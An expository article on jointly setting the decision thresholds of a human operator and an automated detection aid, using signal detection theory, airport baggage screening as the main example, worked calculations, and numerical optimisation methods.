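# Setting the decision thresholds of a human and an automated aid together

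## One detector, one threshold, and what changes when there are two

At an airport checkpoint, a machine X-rays every cabin bag, and explosives-detection software draws a frame around any part of the image that could be explosive material. A security officer, the screener, looks at the same image and decides within seconds whether to let the bag pass or have a colleague search it. Advanced systems detect 75% to 90% of explosives and raise false alarms at a rate of 6% to 20%, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). The screener therefore has reason to take the frame seriously but not to trust it completely.

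Two thresholds determine how well this pair performs. An engineer chooses how strong the evidence must be before the software raises an alert, and the screener chooses how suspicious a bag must look before sending it to be searched. If the software alerts at the slightest hint, an alert is weak evidence, and the screener should want more evidence of their own before acting on it. If the software rarely alerts, an alert is strong evidence, but its absence is less reassuring. The engineer can accept more false alarms if the screener is good at dismissing them. Because each threshold depends on the other, the two have to be set together.

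The same problem arises wherever an automated detector reports to a person who has other evidence and makes the final decision, such as on flight decks, in power plant control rooms, and in medical image reading. Here, the *aid* is the automated detector or classifier, and an *alert* is its "signal present" output. Both an alert and the absence of one give the person information.

### Signal, noise and the cutoff

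The standard tool for such problems is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s. In each case, either a signal is present (the bag contains a bomb) or there is only noise (it does not). The detector, whether a person or a machine, reduces what it observes to a single number, the evidence, and a higher number means a signal is more likely. Observation is imperfect, so harmless bags produce a spread of values and dangerous bags produce another, centred higher. The two distributions overlap, so a hair dryer may score higher than a well-hidden bomb.

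The detector compares this number with a *cutoff*, c, and answers "signal" if the number is above c and "no signal" if it is below. A "signal" answer is a hit if a signal is there and a false alarm if it is not; a "no signal" answer is a miss if a signal is there and a correct rejection if it is not. Two probabilities describe all four outcomes. The *hit rate*, P_D, is the probability of answering "signal" when there is a signal, and the *false-alarm rate*, P_F, is the probability of answering "signal" when there is none. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates.

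How well a detector can separate the two states is a different matter from where its cutoff lies. The usual measure of this *sensitivity* is d′ (read "d-prime"), which counts how many standard deviations separate the mean of the signal distribution from the mean of the noise distribution. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, anyone who knows the two rates can compute it:

d′ = z(P_D) − z(P_F)

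Here z converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Huegli and colleagues give a range of hit rates and false-alarm rates for explosives detectors. If the lowest hit rate goes with the lowest false-alarm rate, and the highest with the highest, then a detector at the low end has a hit rate of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 6% and a d′ of 2.2, and one at the high end has a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a d′ of 2.1. The two are almost equally good at telling explosives from harmless objects, and most of the difference between them lies in the cutoff, even though a screener sees more than three times as many false alarms from the second.

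A graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis shows the distinction. As the cutoff falls from very high to very low, the detector moves from the lower left corner, where it never answers "signal", to the upper right corner, where it always does. The path between them is the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"), which contains all the pairs of rates that the detector can reach by moving its cutoff. A greater d′, which requires better evidence, gives a curve that bulges further towards the upper left.

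### The best threshold for a lone detector

Where on the curve should a detector operate if its answer is final? That depends on how common signals are and on what the two errors cost. Take a case with evidence x. Let f₁(x) be the height of the signal distribution at that point and f₀(x) the height of the noise distribution. Answering "signal" risks a false alarm, and the expected loss is proportional to P(noise) × f₀(x) × the cost of a false alarm. Answering "no signal" risks a miss, with an expected loss proportional to P(signal) × f₁(x) × the cost of a miss. The better answer is the one with the smaller loss, and a little rearranging turns this into a rule: answer "signal" whenever f₁(x)/f₀(x) exceeds

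η = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The cost of a false alarm here is how much more it costs than a correct rejection, and the cost of a miss is how much more it costs than a hit. The likelihood ratio, f₁(x)/f₀(x), is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a signal than if there is none. A decision rule in this form is a *threshold*, and η, the cost-and-prior ratio, is the best threshold for a lone detector.

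Each threshold corresponds to a cutoff on the evidence scale. Put zero midway between the two means, so that noise centres on −d′/2 and signals on +d′/2. For normal distributions of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point x is then simply x multiplied by d′, and the best cutoff is

c = ln(η) / d′

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) work through a case in which d′ is 1 and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. With signals and noise equally common, η is 0.5 and the cutoff is ln(0.5)/1 = −0.693. The cutoff is below the midpoint because misses are worse, so the detector should answer "signal" even when the evidence slightly favours noise. The table compares this cutoff with three others, counting a false alarm as one unit of loss and a miss as two.

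| Cutoff | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 31% | 7% | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 69% | 31% | 0.46 |
| −0.693 | 0.50 | 88% | 58% | 0.40 |
| −1.5 | 0.22 | 98% | 84% | 0.44 |

With evidence this weak, finding most of the signals means accepting a high false-alarm rate, here 58%. A better detector needs a smaller shift because the formula divides by d′. With d′ = 2 and the same η, the best cutoff is −0.35, and the detector has a higher hit rate (91%) and a much lower false-alarm rate (26%).

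Rare signals raise the optimal cutoff, which counters the effect of costly misses. If one bag in a thousand is dangerous, the odds against a signal are 999 to 1. A miss would have to be 999 times as costly as a false alarm to bring η back to 1 and the cutoff to the midpoint.

The formula for the cutoff assumes that the two distributions are equally wide, and for baggage screeners they are not. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners inspect bags normally and then with an instruction to answer "target present" more readily. Their d′ fell, although under the equal-width model a change of cutoff alone would have left it the same. In another experiment, confidence ratings from 124 officers implied a signal distribution about twice as wide as the noise distribution. The signal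 distribution may be wider because prohibited items vary in how hard they are to spot. The rule that compares the likelihood ratio with η holds for distributions of any shape, but converting it to a cutoff of ln(η)/d′ requires equal widths. Numbers from the equal-width model are therefore best read as illustrations when the detector is a person searching an image.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint at which an aid displayed "Danger" or "Safe" with each image, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. One version of the aid had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which correspond to a cutoff of zero and a threshold of 1. If the two errors are equally bad, η is 70/30, or 2.33, and the best cutoff for an aid working alone is about 0.5. At that cutoff, the aid would have been right on 83% of bags instead of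 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 9% and a hit rate of 63%. Its actual cutoff was therefore too low for a detector working alone. But a student looked at every image and gave the final answer, and η is not enough to determine whether the cutoff was too low for the two of them together.

### Two detectors

There are two basic ways to connect detectors. In a *tandem* arrangement, one member passes its verdict to another, who also has evidence and makes the decision. In a *parallel* arrangement, every member reaches a verdict separately, and a rule such as "search the bag if either detector objects" combines the verdicts. Airports use something close to both. The checkpoint described above is a tandem, because the screener judges each of the software's alerts on the screen. Huegli and colleagues also describe an alternative in which every bag with an alert goes straight to a further search. If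 the screener still inspects the remaining bags, that amounts to a parallel arrangement with the either-objects rule, and the screener cannot overrule the software.

With two members, a well-run tandem can never do worse than a parallel pair. The person at the end of the tandem could always reduce their own evidence to a yes or no and apply the combining rule themselves. Usually they can do better, because they know whether their own evidence was overwhelming or marginal. The aid's evidence, by contrast, reaches them only as an alert or no alert. (A real explosives detector also marks a place in the image, which helps the screener's search. The basic model leaves this out.)

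Most of the theory assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the true state is known, one member's evidence gives no further information about the other's. The aid and the human may still agree most of the time, since both respond to the same truth. But among bags that contain a bomb, those the software misses must be no harder for the screener than those it catches. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, because the two likelihood ratios can then be multiplied. It is optimistic at a checkpoint, where both members examine the same X-ray image and a dense object lying over the bomb may defeat both. Meyer and Kuchar adopt the assumption but point out that real aids and operators often receive correlated information, which reduces what the pair can gain.

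The study of combined detectors goes back to Pollack and Madans's *On the performance of a combination of detectors* (1964). The detailed analysis of a human paired with an automated monitor begins with Sorkin and Woods's *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), which allowed for partly correlated evidence. Sorkin and Woods observed that designers usually set the monitor to optimise its own hit and false-alarm rates, and showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the human and the machine together.

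An engineer can test a device in a laboratory without a screener, and regulation has encouraged testing devices alone. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on XP-DITE, a research project on airport checkpoint design, described European rules as concerned mainly with the types of equipment allowed and their individual detection performance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that designers also tend to set the cutoff low because they assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alert. That reasoning is sound for a detector working alone, but not for one paired with a person, because the detector's answer is then no longer the final decision.

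An alert changes the odds that a bag is dangerous, and those odds are part of η, so the screener's best cutoff changes with them. How far it should move depends on the aid's setting. With the two explosives detectors of nearly equal sensitivity, an alert from the stricter one (75% hits, 6% false alarms) multiplies the odds of an explosive by 12.5, because an alert is that many times more likely with a bomb than without one. An alert from the laxer one (90% and 20%) multiplies them by only 4.5. The lax setting has the larger effect when there is no alert, dividing the odds by 8, compared with about 4 for the strict setting. A screener who makes good use of the aid therefore needs two *contingent cutoffs*, a lower one after an alert and a higher one after no alert, and both become wrong if the aid's threshold changes.

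Suppose the engineer is setting the aid's threshold for a screener who uses two such cutoffs. Some bags look so suspicious that they exceed both, and the screener sends them to be searched with or without an alert. Others look so innocent that they fall below both, and the screener lets them pass either way. The aid's output changes the decision only for the bags in between. Neither a false alarm on a plainly innocent bag nor a miss on a plainly suspicious one harms the team, beyond taking a moment's attention. The best setting for the aid therefore depends on how often harmless bags fall into the middle band compared with dangerous ones. An engineer who sets the aid's threshold to η counts all of its errors in full, including those the screener would have corrected.

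The width and position of that band depend on the screener's two cutoffs. Those cutoffs depend on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, which depend on the threshold the engineer is trying to choose.

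## The equations that tie the two thresholds together

Fixing one member of the pair at a time breaks this circle. Bayes' rule gives the screener's best thresholds when the aid's settings are fixed, and a short calculation gives the aid's best threshold when the screener's are fixed. This produces three equations, two for the screener's thresholds and one for the aid's. Ekchian and Tenney published them in 1982 in *Detection Networks*, and Papastavrou and Athans, in *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*, restated them for two detectors in tandem. They hold for any such pair, whether its members are people, machines or one of each.

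### The human's two thresholds

Suppose the aid's hit rate P_D and false-alarm rate P_F are fixed and the screener knows both. Before the software has processed a bag, the odds against a signal are P(noise)/P(signal). An alert changes them. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old ones multiplied by the probability of an alert when there is only noise, relative to its probability when there is a signal:

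P(noise | alert) / P(signal | alert) = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [P_F / P_D]

The vertical bar means "given". After the alert, the screener is in the position of a lone detector for whom signals have become more common. The errors cost what they did before, and the image is the same, so only the odds inside η need replacing. The same reasoning applies when there is no alert, and the two thresholds are

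after an alert: η₁ = η × P_F / P_D

after no alert: η₀ = η × (1 − P_F) / (1 − P_D)

If the aid is better than chance, P_D is larger than P_F, so η₁ is below η and η₀ is above it. Papastavrou and Athans point out that the aid's two messages could have any labels, because the one that is relatively more probable when a signal is present always serves as the alert.

The stricter explosives detector from the previous section had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. If one bag in a thousand contains an explosive and a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, η is about 10. The screener's threshold is then 0.8 after an alert and 38 without one. Without an alert, a search is worthwhile only if the image is at least 38 times as likely for a bag with an explosive as for a harmless bag. After an alert, a search is worthwhile even if the image is slightly more likely for a harmless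 bag, although only about one in 81 of the bags with alerts contains an explosive.

Psychologists call this the contingent criterion model, after Robinson and Sorkin's *A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection* (1985). Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, present it as the formula for a lone detector, with the prior probability of a signal replaced by its probability given an alarm or given no alarm. Manufacturers do not normally report these conditional probabilities. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, distinguish an aid's diagnostic values, P_D and P_F, from its predictive values, the probabilities that an alert or its absence is correct. Only the predictive values change when signals become rarer. To work them out, a screener who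 is given only the diagnostic values also has to know how common explosives are and combine the two correctly.

Taking logarithms and subtracting one threshold from the other gives

ln η₀ − ln η₁ = ln [ P_D (1 − P_F) / ( P_F (1 − P_D) ) ]

The cost-and-prior ratio cancels out, so the best gap between the two log thresholds depends only on the aid. Meyer and Kuchar credit this result to Murrell's *Combination of Evidence in a Probabilistic Visual Search and Detection Task* (1977). If one screener dreads missing a bomb and another dreads holding up the queue, they should set different thresholds, but with the same aid, the gap between each screener's two thresholds should be the same. The best gap is zero for an aid that does no better than chance and grows without limit as the aid approaches perfection. Because it doesn't depend on costs, experimenters can compare it with the gap people actually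 leave without finding out how much each person minds a miss.

The gap alone does not determine the thresholds. The strict explosives detector requires a gap of 3.85, and the lax one (90% hits, 20% false alarms) requires nearly the same gap, 3.58. But most of the strict detector's gap comes from its alerts, while most of the lax detector's gap comes from the absence of alerts. A screener who switched machines and kept the old thresholds would have them about the right distance apart but in the wrong positions.

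Meyer and Kuchar describe the best difference between the human's cutoffs as independent of the human's own sensitivity. This is true when the cutoffs are expressed as log likelihood ratios. On the evidence scale, the difference must be divided by the human's d′, so a screener with d′ = 2 should move the cutoff half as far as one with d′ = 1, because the same step along the scale changes the log likelihood ratio twice as much for the more sensitive screener.

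### The aid's threshold

Now hold the screener still. Let D₁ and F₁ be the screener's hit rate and false-alarm rate after an alert, and D₀ and F₀ the same two rates after no alert. The team's false-alarm rate is an average of F₁ and F₀, weighted by how often the aid raises an alert over harmless bags, and its hit rate is an average of the same kind:

team false-alarm rate = P_F F₁ + (1 − P_F) F₀ = F₀ + P_F (F₁ − F₀)

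team hit rate = P_D D₁ + (1 − P_D) D₀ = D₀ + P_D (D₁ − D₀)

Papastavrou and Athans use these averages to draw an ROC curve for the whole team. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on aided detection, uses them to calculate the best sensitivity that a person with an aid could achieve.

The team's expected cost per case is

P(noise) × cost of a false alarm × team false-alarm rate + P(signal) × cost of a miss × (1 − team hit rate)

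The engineer controls only P_F and P_D. The terms that contain F₀ and D₀ alone are the same wherever the aid's cutoff lies, so they can't affect the choice. What remains is the cost of a lone detector with two changes: the cost of a false alarm is multiplied by F₁ − F₀, and the cost of a miss by D₁ − D₀. The rule for a lone detector then gives the answer directly. The aid should raise an alert whenever its own likelihood ratio exceeds

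η_A = η × (F₁ − F₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

F₁ − F₀ is the share of harmless bags that the screener would search after an alert but pass without one. D₁ − D₀ is the corresponding share of dangerous bags. These bags fall in the middle band, between the screener's two cutoffs. The aid's errors on any other bag don't change the outcome, because the screener would make the same decision with or without an alert.

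If that band holds a larger share of the harmless bags than of the dangerous ones, the ratio is above 1 and the aid should be stricter than a lone detector. If it holds a larger share of the dangerous bags, the aid should be more lenient. When the shares are equal, the aid's best threshold is η. This happens, for example, when η is 1, the distributions are normal and equally wide, and the aid's cutoff is at the midpoint. The screener's cutoffs then lie equally far on either side of zero, and neither they nor the aid's cutoff needs to change.

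The three equations do not depend on normal distributions. Papastavrou and Athans interpret them geometrically, using the fact that the slope of an ROC curve at any point equals the threshold that puts a detector there. The straight line between the human's two operating points on the human's ROC curve has slope (D₁ − D₀)/(F₁ − F₀), and the aid performs best where the slope of its own curve, multiplied by the slope of that line, equals η. The human's equations have the same form. The slope of the human's curve must equal η when multiplied by P_D/P_F after an alert, or by (1 − P_D)/(1 − P_F) after no alert. In each equation, the strength of one member's evidence at the threshold, multiplied by the strength of what the other contributes, balances the costs and the odds.

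The shape of the distributions affects the solutions, sometimes drastically. Papastavrou and Athans solve the equations for evidence that follows exponential distributions, which can arise when a signal makes the readings more variable without changing their average. If the aid is the better detector, the human should answer "signal" after every alert, regardless of their own evidence. With these distributions the likelihood ratio has a minimum, so there is a limit to how strongly any observation can count against a signal. The human's threshold after an alert lies below that minimum, so no observation could justify overruling the aid. Normal distributions have no such minimum, so some possible observation will always be strong enough to outweigh an alert, though it may be very rare.

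### One step of an example

This example uses Meyer and Kuchar's case again, in which η is 0.5, with a d′ of 1 for both the aid and the human. Because the human's d′ is 1, the human's cutoff equals the logarithm of the threshold. The table gives the human's best cutoffs for four settings of the aid's cutoff. Meyer and Kuchar's illustration sets the aid's cutoff at −0.3.

| Aid's cutoff | Aid's hit rate | Aid's false-alarm rate | Human's cutoff after an alert | Human's cutoff after no alert | Gap |
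|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.693 | 88% | 58% | −1.12 | 0.60 | 1.72 |
| −0.3 | 79% | 42% | −1.32 | 0.31 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | −1.50 | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | −2.22 | −0.39 | 1.83 |

As the aid becomes stricter, both of the human's cutoffs fall, but the gap between them hardly changes. When the aid's threshold is 1, it misses so many signals that the human should lean towards "signal" even when there is no alert.

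An engineer who treats the aid as a lone detector will put it at −0.693. From there the calculation runs as follows.

1. The aid's hit rate is 0.884 and its false-alarm rate 0.577. The human's threshold after an alert is 0.5 × 0.577/0.884 = 0.326, which is a cutoff of −1.12. After no alert it is 0.5 × 0.423/0.116 = 1.82, a cutoff of 0.60.
2. With these cutoffs, the human has a hit rate of 0.947 and a false-alarm rate of 0.732 after an alert. After no alert the rates are 0.461 and 0.136.
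3. The alert therefore changes the human's answer in 0.596 of the noise cases and 0.486 of the signal cases.
4. The aid's best threshold is 0.5 × 0.596/0.486 = 0.613, which is a cutoff of −0.49.

So the aid should be stricter than it would be alone. The band between the human's two cutoffs is centered at about −0.26, on the noise side of the scale, and contains more noise cases than signal cases. Even without an alert, this human will find many of the signals that a lone detector would need a low cutoff to catch.

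Moving the aid from −0.693 to −0.49, while the human's cutoffs stay where they are, lowers the average cost per case only slightly, from 0.349 to 0.347. A lone detector's lowest average cost on the same scale is 0.40, so almost all of the gain in this example comes from the human's use of two cutoffs.

The correction can also lower the aid's threshold. In Zhou's simulated subway checkpoint, the aid's cutoff was zero, which is too low for a detector working alone. Suppose the student viewing the images is as sensitive as the aid, with a d′ of 1.68, and uses the best contingent cutoffs, which are −0.32 after "Danger" and 1.33 after "Safe". The aid's output then changes the student's answer for 29% of the harmless bags and 56% of the dangerous ones. The aid's best threshold falls from 2.33 to 1.18, and its best cutoff falls from 0.50 to 0.10, close to the actual cutoff of zero.

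In both cases the aid moves towards the middle of its scale. Rhim and Goyal (2012), in *Social Teaching*, found a similar pattern in a chain of decision-makers where each sees the earlier decisions and some private evidence, and only the last decision counts. They proved that with two members, the last one does not decide best when both start from the true prior probability. With normally distributed evidence, the earlier member should act as if an unlikely state were more likely than it is. Rhim and Goyal call this being open-minded, and explain it as a trade-off between being right and being informative. If signals are rare, an adviser who wants only to be right will almost always answer "no signal", and the next person will learn little from that answer. An adviser with a more moderate cutoff makes more mistakes but gives the next person more information. Unlike in the tandem pair described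 here, the second member in their model does not know what the first believes, and interprets the advice as if they both held the second member's beliefs.

### From detection networks to warnings

After working on the tandem equations with Athans, Papastavrou applied them to product warnings and alarms with Lehto. Their paper, *A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model* (Lehto and Papastavrou, 1991), treats the warning and the person who receives it as two detectors working on the same problem. It compares a warning that is always present, such as a printed label, with one that appears selectively, and shows that selectivity always increases effectiveness.

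The human's equations show why. A permanent label is an aid with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. P_F/P_D is then 1, and the reader's threshold stays at η. The label may teach someone that a hazard exists, but once they know that, it can't help them tell a dangerous occasion from a safe one. A selective warning has a hit rate above its false-alarm rate, so it gives the person a reason to use two thresholds. A person who uses them well can't do worse than before, because ignoring the warning remains an option. (People who use a selective warning badly can do worse, which the model in this form leaves out.)

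The aid's equation implies that the best threshold for a warning generally differs from the one that signal detection theory gives for a single decision-maker. Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) stated this in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*. They studied a system that warns drivers when a gap in oncoming traffic is probably too short for overtaking, and drivers in a simulator did best with the threshold from the team model. Sorkin and Woods had reached the same conclusion in 1985. Lehto and Papastavrou's model, which they called the distributed signal detection model, tied it to the explicit conditions from the theory of detection networks, so that a designer could calculate how far to move the threshold and in which direction.

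The two thresholds do not always differ, since they coincide in the symmetrical case described above. A team also does not always need a stricter warning than a lone detector would. In the subway calculation, the team needed a more lenient aid. A designer might expect a stricter one because people get tired of false alarms, but the model does not include fatigue or annoyance. Its corrections depend only on which cases fall between the human's two cutoffs.

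### What the derivation assumes

The same η appears in all three equations because the derivation assumes that the engineer and the screener agree on how bad each kind of error is. If the screener minds delays more than the airport does, the screener's equations will have a different η from the engineer's, and the thresholds will settle at a different pair of values.

Meyer and Kuchar add the condition that the costs do not depend on what the aid did. Under this condition, an alert changes the odds in η but leaves the rest of η the same. In practice, a screener may be in far more trouble for missing a bomb after overruling an alert than for missing one that the software also missed. For that screener, a miss has a higher cost after an alert, so the threshold η₁ should fall further than the equation gives. The gap between the two log thresholds would then depend on the blame for a miss as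 well as on the aid.

Conditional independence is the most important assumption in these equations. In the human's equations, it allows the screener to multiply the likelihood ratio of the image by that of the alert, using the same P_F/P_D for every bag. In the aid's equation, it ensures that D₁ and F₁ do not vary with the strength of the aid's evidence. Akofor (2026), in *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection*, derives the general version for any network of detectors without loops. If the detectors' observations are conditionally independent, the expected cost splits into products of probabilities. Each detector's best rule then depends on the others only through how often they give each answer in each state of the world. Without independence, a detector would need to know how the others respond to the particular case.

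Suppose, for instance, that dense objects make the software more likely to alert and the screener more suspicious. Over all bags, the strict detector has its usual hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 6%, but among bags with a dense object, suppose the rates are 90% and 20%. An alert on such a bag should divide the screener's threshold by 4.5, but a screener who applies the overall rates will divide it by 12.5. That screener counts the dense object twice, once when looking at the image and again when responding to the alert.

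A screener who knew these separate rates could still make good use of the aid, but this is harder when nobody knows how the aid's judgements correlate with the screener's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines how a person can combine their own judgement with an AI's under that uncertainty. If the pattern of correlation is known, almost any new information from the AI allows some combined rule to beat the human alone. Without that knowledge, the human needs something much stronger, a guarantee that whatever the AI adds is related to the truth in a known way. For yes-or-no decisions, the paper shows that combining the two can ensure an improvement when their errors are negatively correlated, but at a checkpoint a positive correlation is more likely.

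The human's equations also assume that the human knows the aid's error rates. Douer and Meyer describe this knowledge, along with perfect rationality, as part of a best-case scenario. A screener who thinks the software is better than it is will put the wrong P_F and P_D into the equations and set the two thresholds too far apart.

The aid's equation depends on fewer assumptions about the screener. It uses the rates at which the screener actually answers "signal", and holds whether or not there is a good reason behind them. It also allows for people who look harder after an alert. Meyer and Kuchar report that a 1995 experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto gave some evidence of this, as participants apparently operated on one ROC curve after an alert and on another without one. A single band between two cutoffs no longer describes such people, but the formula with D₁, F₁, D₀ and F₀ still holds.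 An engineer could therefore set the aid by measuring those four rates in real screeners, without assuming that anyone applies Bayes' rule, but couldn't find the rates by testing the device alone.

The four rates are also valid only as long as the screener's habits stay the same, and moving the aid's threshold gives the screener a reason to change them. In the worked example, moving the threshold from −0.693 to −0.49 reduces the aid's hit rate from 88% to 84% and its false-alarm rate from 58% to 50%. The screener's cutoffs of −1.12 and 0.60 were the best choice for the aid's old rates, and a screener who learns the new rates should adjust both cutoffs.

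## Finding the joint optimum

When the screener adjusts, the aid's best threshold moves again, and the screener's cutoffs must change too. The joint optimum is the set of three thresholds, one for the aid and two for the screener, with the lowest expected team cost. With normal distributions, no formula gives these thresholds directly, so an engineer has to search for them numerically. The three main methods are sweeping through the aid's possible settings, updating the aid's threshold and the screener's cutoffs in turn, and searching from many starting points.

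Comparing cases with different costs and priors requires a common scale. Here the expected cost is

η/(1 + η) × P_F + 1/(1 + η) × (1 − P_D)

where P_F and P_D are the false-alarm rate and hit rate of whoever makes the final decision. The two weights add up to 1. If both errors are equally bad, the result is simply the share of cases decided wrongly. In Meyer and Kuchar's case, where η is 0.5 and both members have a d′ of 1, this scale gives two thirds of the average cost per case in the earlier sections, so a lone detector's best result of 0.40 becomes 0.270. The worked figures below are this text's own calculations from the three equations, not published results.

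### Sweeping through the aid's settings

With one aid, the search has only one dimension. Once the aid's cutoff is fixed, the human's equations immediately give the best two cutoffs for the human. The procedure is:

1. Choose a cutoff for the aid and compute its hit rate and false-alarm rate.
2. Compute the human's two thresholds from those rates, and the human's own hit and false-alarm rates after an alert and after no alert.
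3. Compute the team's expected cost.
4. Repeat for closely spaced cutoffs across the whole scale, and keep the cheapest.

The table shows part of such a sweep for Meyer and Kuchar's case.

| Aid's cutoff | Human's cutoff after an alert | Human's cutoff after no alert | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alerts | −0.69 | – | 0.270 |
| −1.5 | −0.84 | 1.25 | 0.250 |
| −0.69 | −1.12 | 0.60 | 0.233 |
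| −0.28 | −1.33 | 0.30 | 0.230 |
| 0 | −1.50 | 0.11 | 0.231 |
| 1 | −2.22 | −0.39 | 0.250 |
| Never alerts | – | −0.69 | 0.270 |

When the aid's cutoff is at either extreme, the aid conveys nothing, and the human does only as well as a lone detector. The cost is lowest at an aid cutoff of about −0.28, but the curve is nearly flat there. Any cutoff between −0.69 and 0 raises the cost by at most 1.4% above the minimum, provided the human adjusts to it. *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis's review of the theory, mentions numerical experiments in which moderate changes in the sensors' thresholds also hardly affected the cost.

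A sweep can't get stuck at a poor solution, because it covers the whole range. But each additional aid multiplies the work. One aid with a hundred settings is quick to sweep, while ten such aids have 10²⁰ combinations.

### Updating one member at a time

The alternating method repeats the single step from the previous section, updating the human's and the aid's thresholds in turn until they stop changing noticeably. Tang, Pattipati and Kleinman developed it in *An algorithm for determining the decision thresholds in a distributed detection problem* (1991) for a team in which several subordinates send their opinions to a primary decision-maker, who also has their own data. An aid and a screener are the smallest such team. The method is called the nonlinear Gauss–Seidel algorithm, after a technique for linear equations that also updates one unknown at a time, using the latest values of the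 others.

Starting with the aid at its lone optimum, the method gives the following results for Meyer and Kuchar's case.

| Round | Aid's cutoff | Human's cutoff after an alert | Human's cutoff after no alert | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −1.12 | 0.60 | 0.2328 |
| 2 | −0.49 | −1.22 | 0.45 | 0.2305 |
| 3 | −0.39 | −1.27 | 0.37 | 0.2299 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −1.30 | 0.34 | 0.2298 |
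| 5 | −0.31 | −1.32 | 0.32 | 0.2297 |
| Limit | −0.28 | −1.33 | 0.30 | 0.2297 |

Each round moves the cutoffs about half of the remaining distance to their limit, which is the solution the sweep found. The cost settles much sooner than the cutoffs do. The aid's first move, from −0.69 to −0.49, achieves almost three quarters of the total saving. An engineer who corrects the aid's threshold once and then lets the human adapt therefore gets most of the benefit.

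The cost cannot rise from one round to the next, since each member could keep its old rule. Tsitsiklis points out that the costs must therefore converge, because they cannot fall below zero, but that nobody had proved that the rules themselves converge. The method also makes no progress if it starts from a solution that neither member can improve alone, even if a better one exists. In practice it has worked well, usually settling within a reasonably small number of rounds.

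### Where the gain comes from

In Meyer and Kuchar's case, the joint optimum is barely better than leaving the aid at its lone setting. Joint setting makes more difference in a second case, where both members have a d′ of 2 and η is 9. That value of η would be right if one case in ten contained a signal and the two errors were equally bad, and the expected cost would then be the proportion of wrong decisions. The aid's optimal threshold when used alone is 1.10. The alternating method moves the threshold to 0.77, 0.62, 0.53 and 0.49, and it settles at about 0.45.

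| | d′ = 1, η = 0.5 | d′ = 2, η = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.270 | 0.070 |
| Pair, aid at its lone optimum | 0.233 | 0.051 |
| Pair, joint optimum | 0.230 | 0.047 |

Setting the aid's threshold where it would be best if the aid worked alone, and giving the human two cutoffs to use with it, achieves 92% of the total improvement in the first case and 83% in the second. Moving the aid's threshold to the joint optimum reduces the pair's loss by a further 1.3% in the first case and 8% in the second.

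The aid's threshold matters more in the second case because the setting that works best for the aid alone is so strict. At that setting, 1.10, the aid catches only 46% of signals, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, and the human must find the rest with little help. At 0.45, the best setting for the team, it catches 71%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%, and the proportion of alerts that are correct drops from 74% to 52%. If the aid made the final decisions at this setting, it would be wrong in 9.6% of cases, hardly better than the 10% it would get wrong by never raising an alert. An engineer testing the aid alone would probably reject this setting. Tsitsiklis therefore warns against treating a sensor's message as a tentative decision.

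Two cases can't show how large the gain is in general. *Designing an Organization in a Hypothesis Testing Framework* (Papastavrou, Pothiawala and Athans, 1989) gives a numerical example in which a consultant sends a yes or no to a primary decision-maker. With optimal rules for both, the team's probability of error was 17% lower than that of the primary decision-maker alone, compared with reductions in cost of 15% and 33% in the two cases above. Allowing the consultant a third possible message reduced the error by another 4%, and giving the primary decision-maker the consultant's full evidence reduced it by only 3% more. In that example at least, a yes or no already conveyed most of what the consultant knew.

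### When neither member can improve alone

The alternating method stops when the human's cutoffs are optimal given the aid's cutoff, and vice versa. Such a solution is called *person-by-person optimal*. The joint optimum must have this property, because otherwise changing one member's settings alone would improve it. Other solutions may have the property too.

The simplest example is an aid that alerts in every case and a human who ignores it. A constant alert gives the human no information, so the human's best threshold stays at η. How the human would respond to no alert doesn't matter, because that never happens. The human answers the same way with or without an alert, so F₁ − F₀ and D₁ − D₀ are both zero in the aid's equation, and every threshold for the aid gives the same result. Since neither can improve the outcome alone, the pair in Meyer and Kuchar's case would stay at a cost of 0.270,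 although they could reach 0.230 if both changed.

Control room operators can stop listening to an alarm that sounds constantly. Retuning the alarm then achieves nothing as long as they ignore it, but they have no reason to start listening while it keeps its old setting.

Tsitsiklis notes that a person-by-person optimum might not even be a *local* optimum, meaning one that no small change can improve, because it rules out improvements from changing one member's thresholds but not from changing several members' at once. The pair just described is not a local optimum, since the cost falls if the aid stays silent for the few most innocent-looking cases and the human becomes slightly stricter when it is silent. A computer program can easily avoid this solution by starting with an aid setting that conveys some information.

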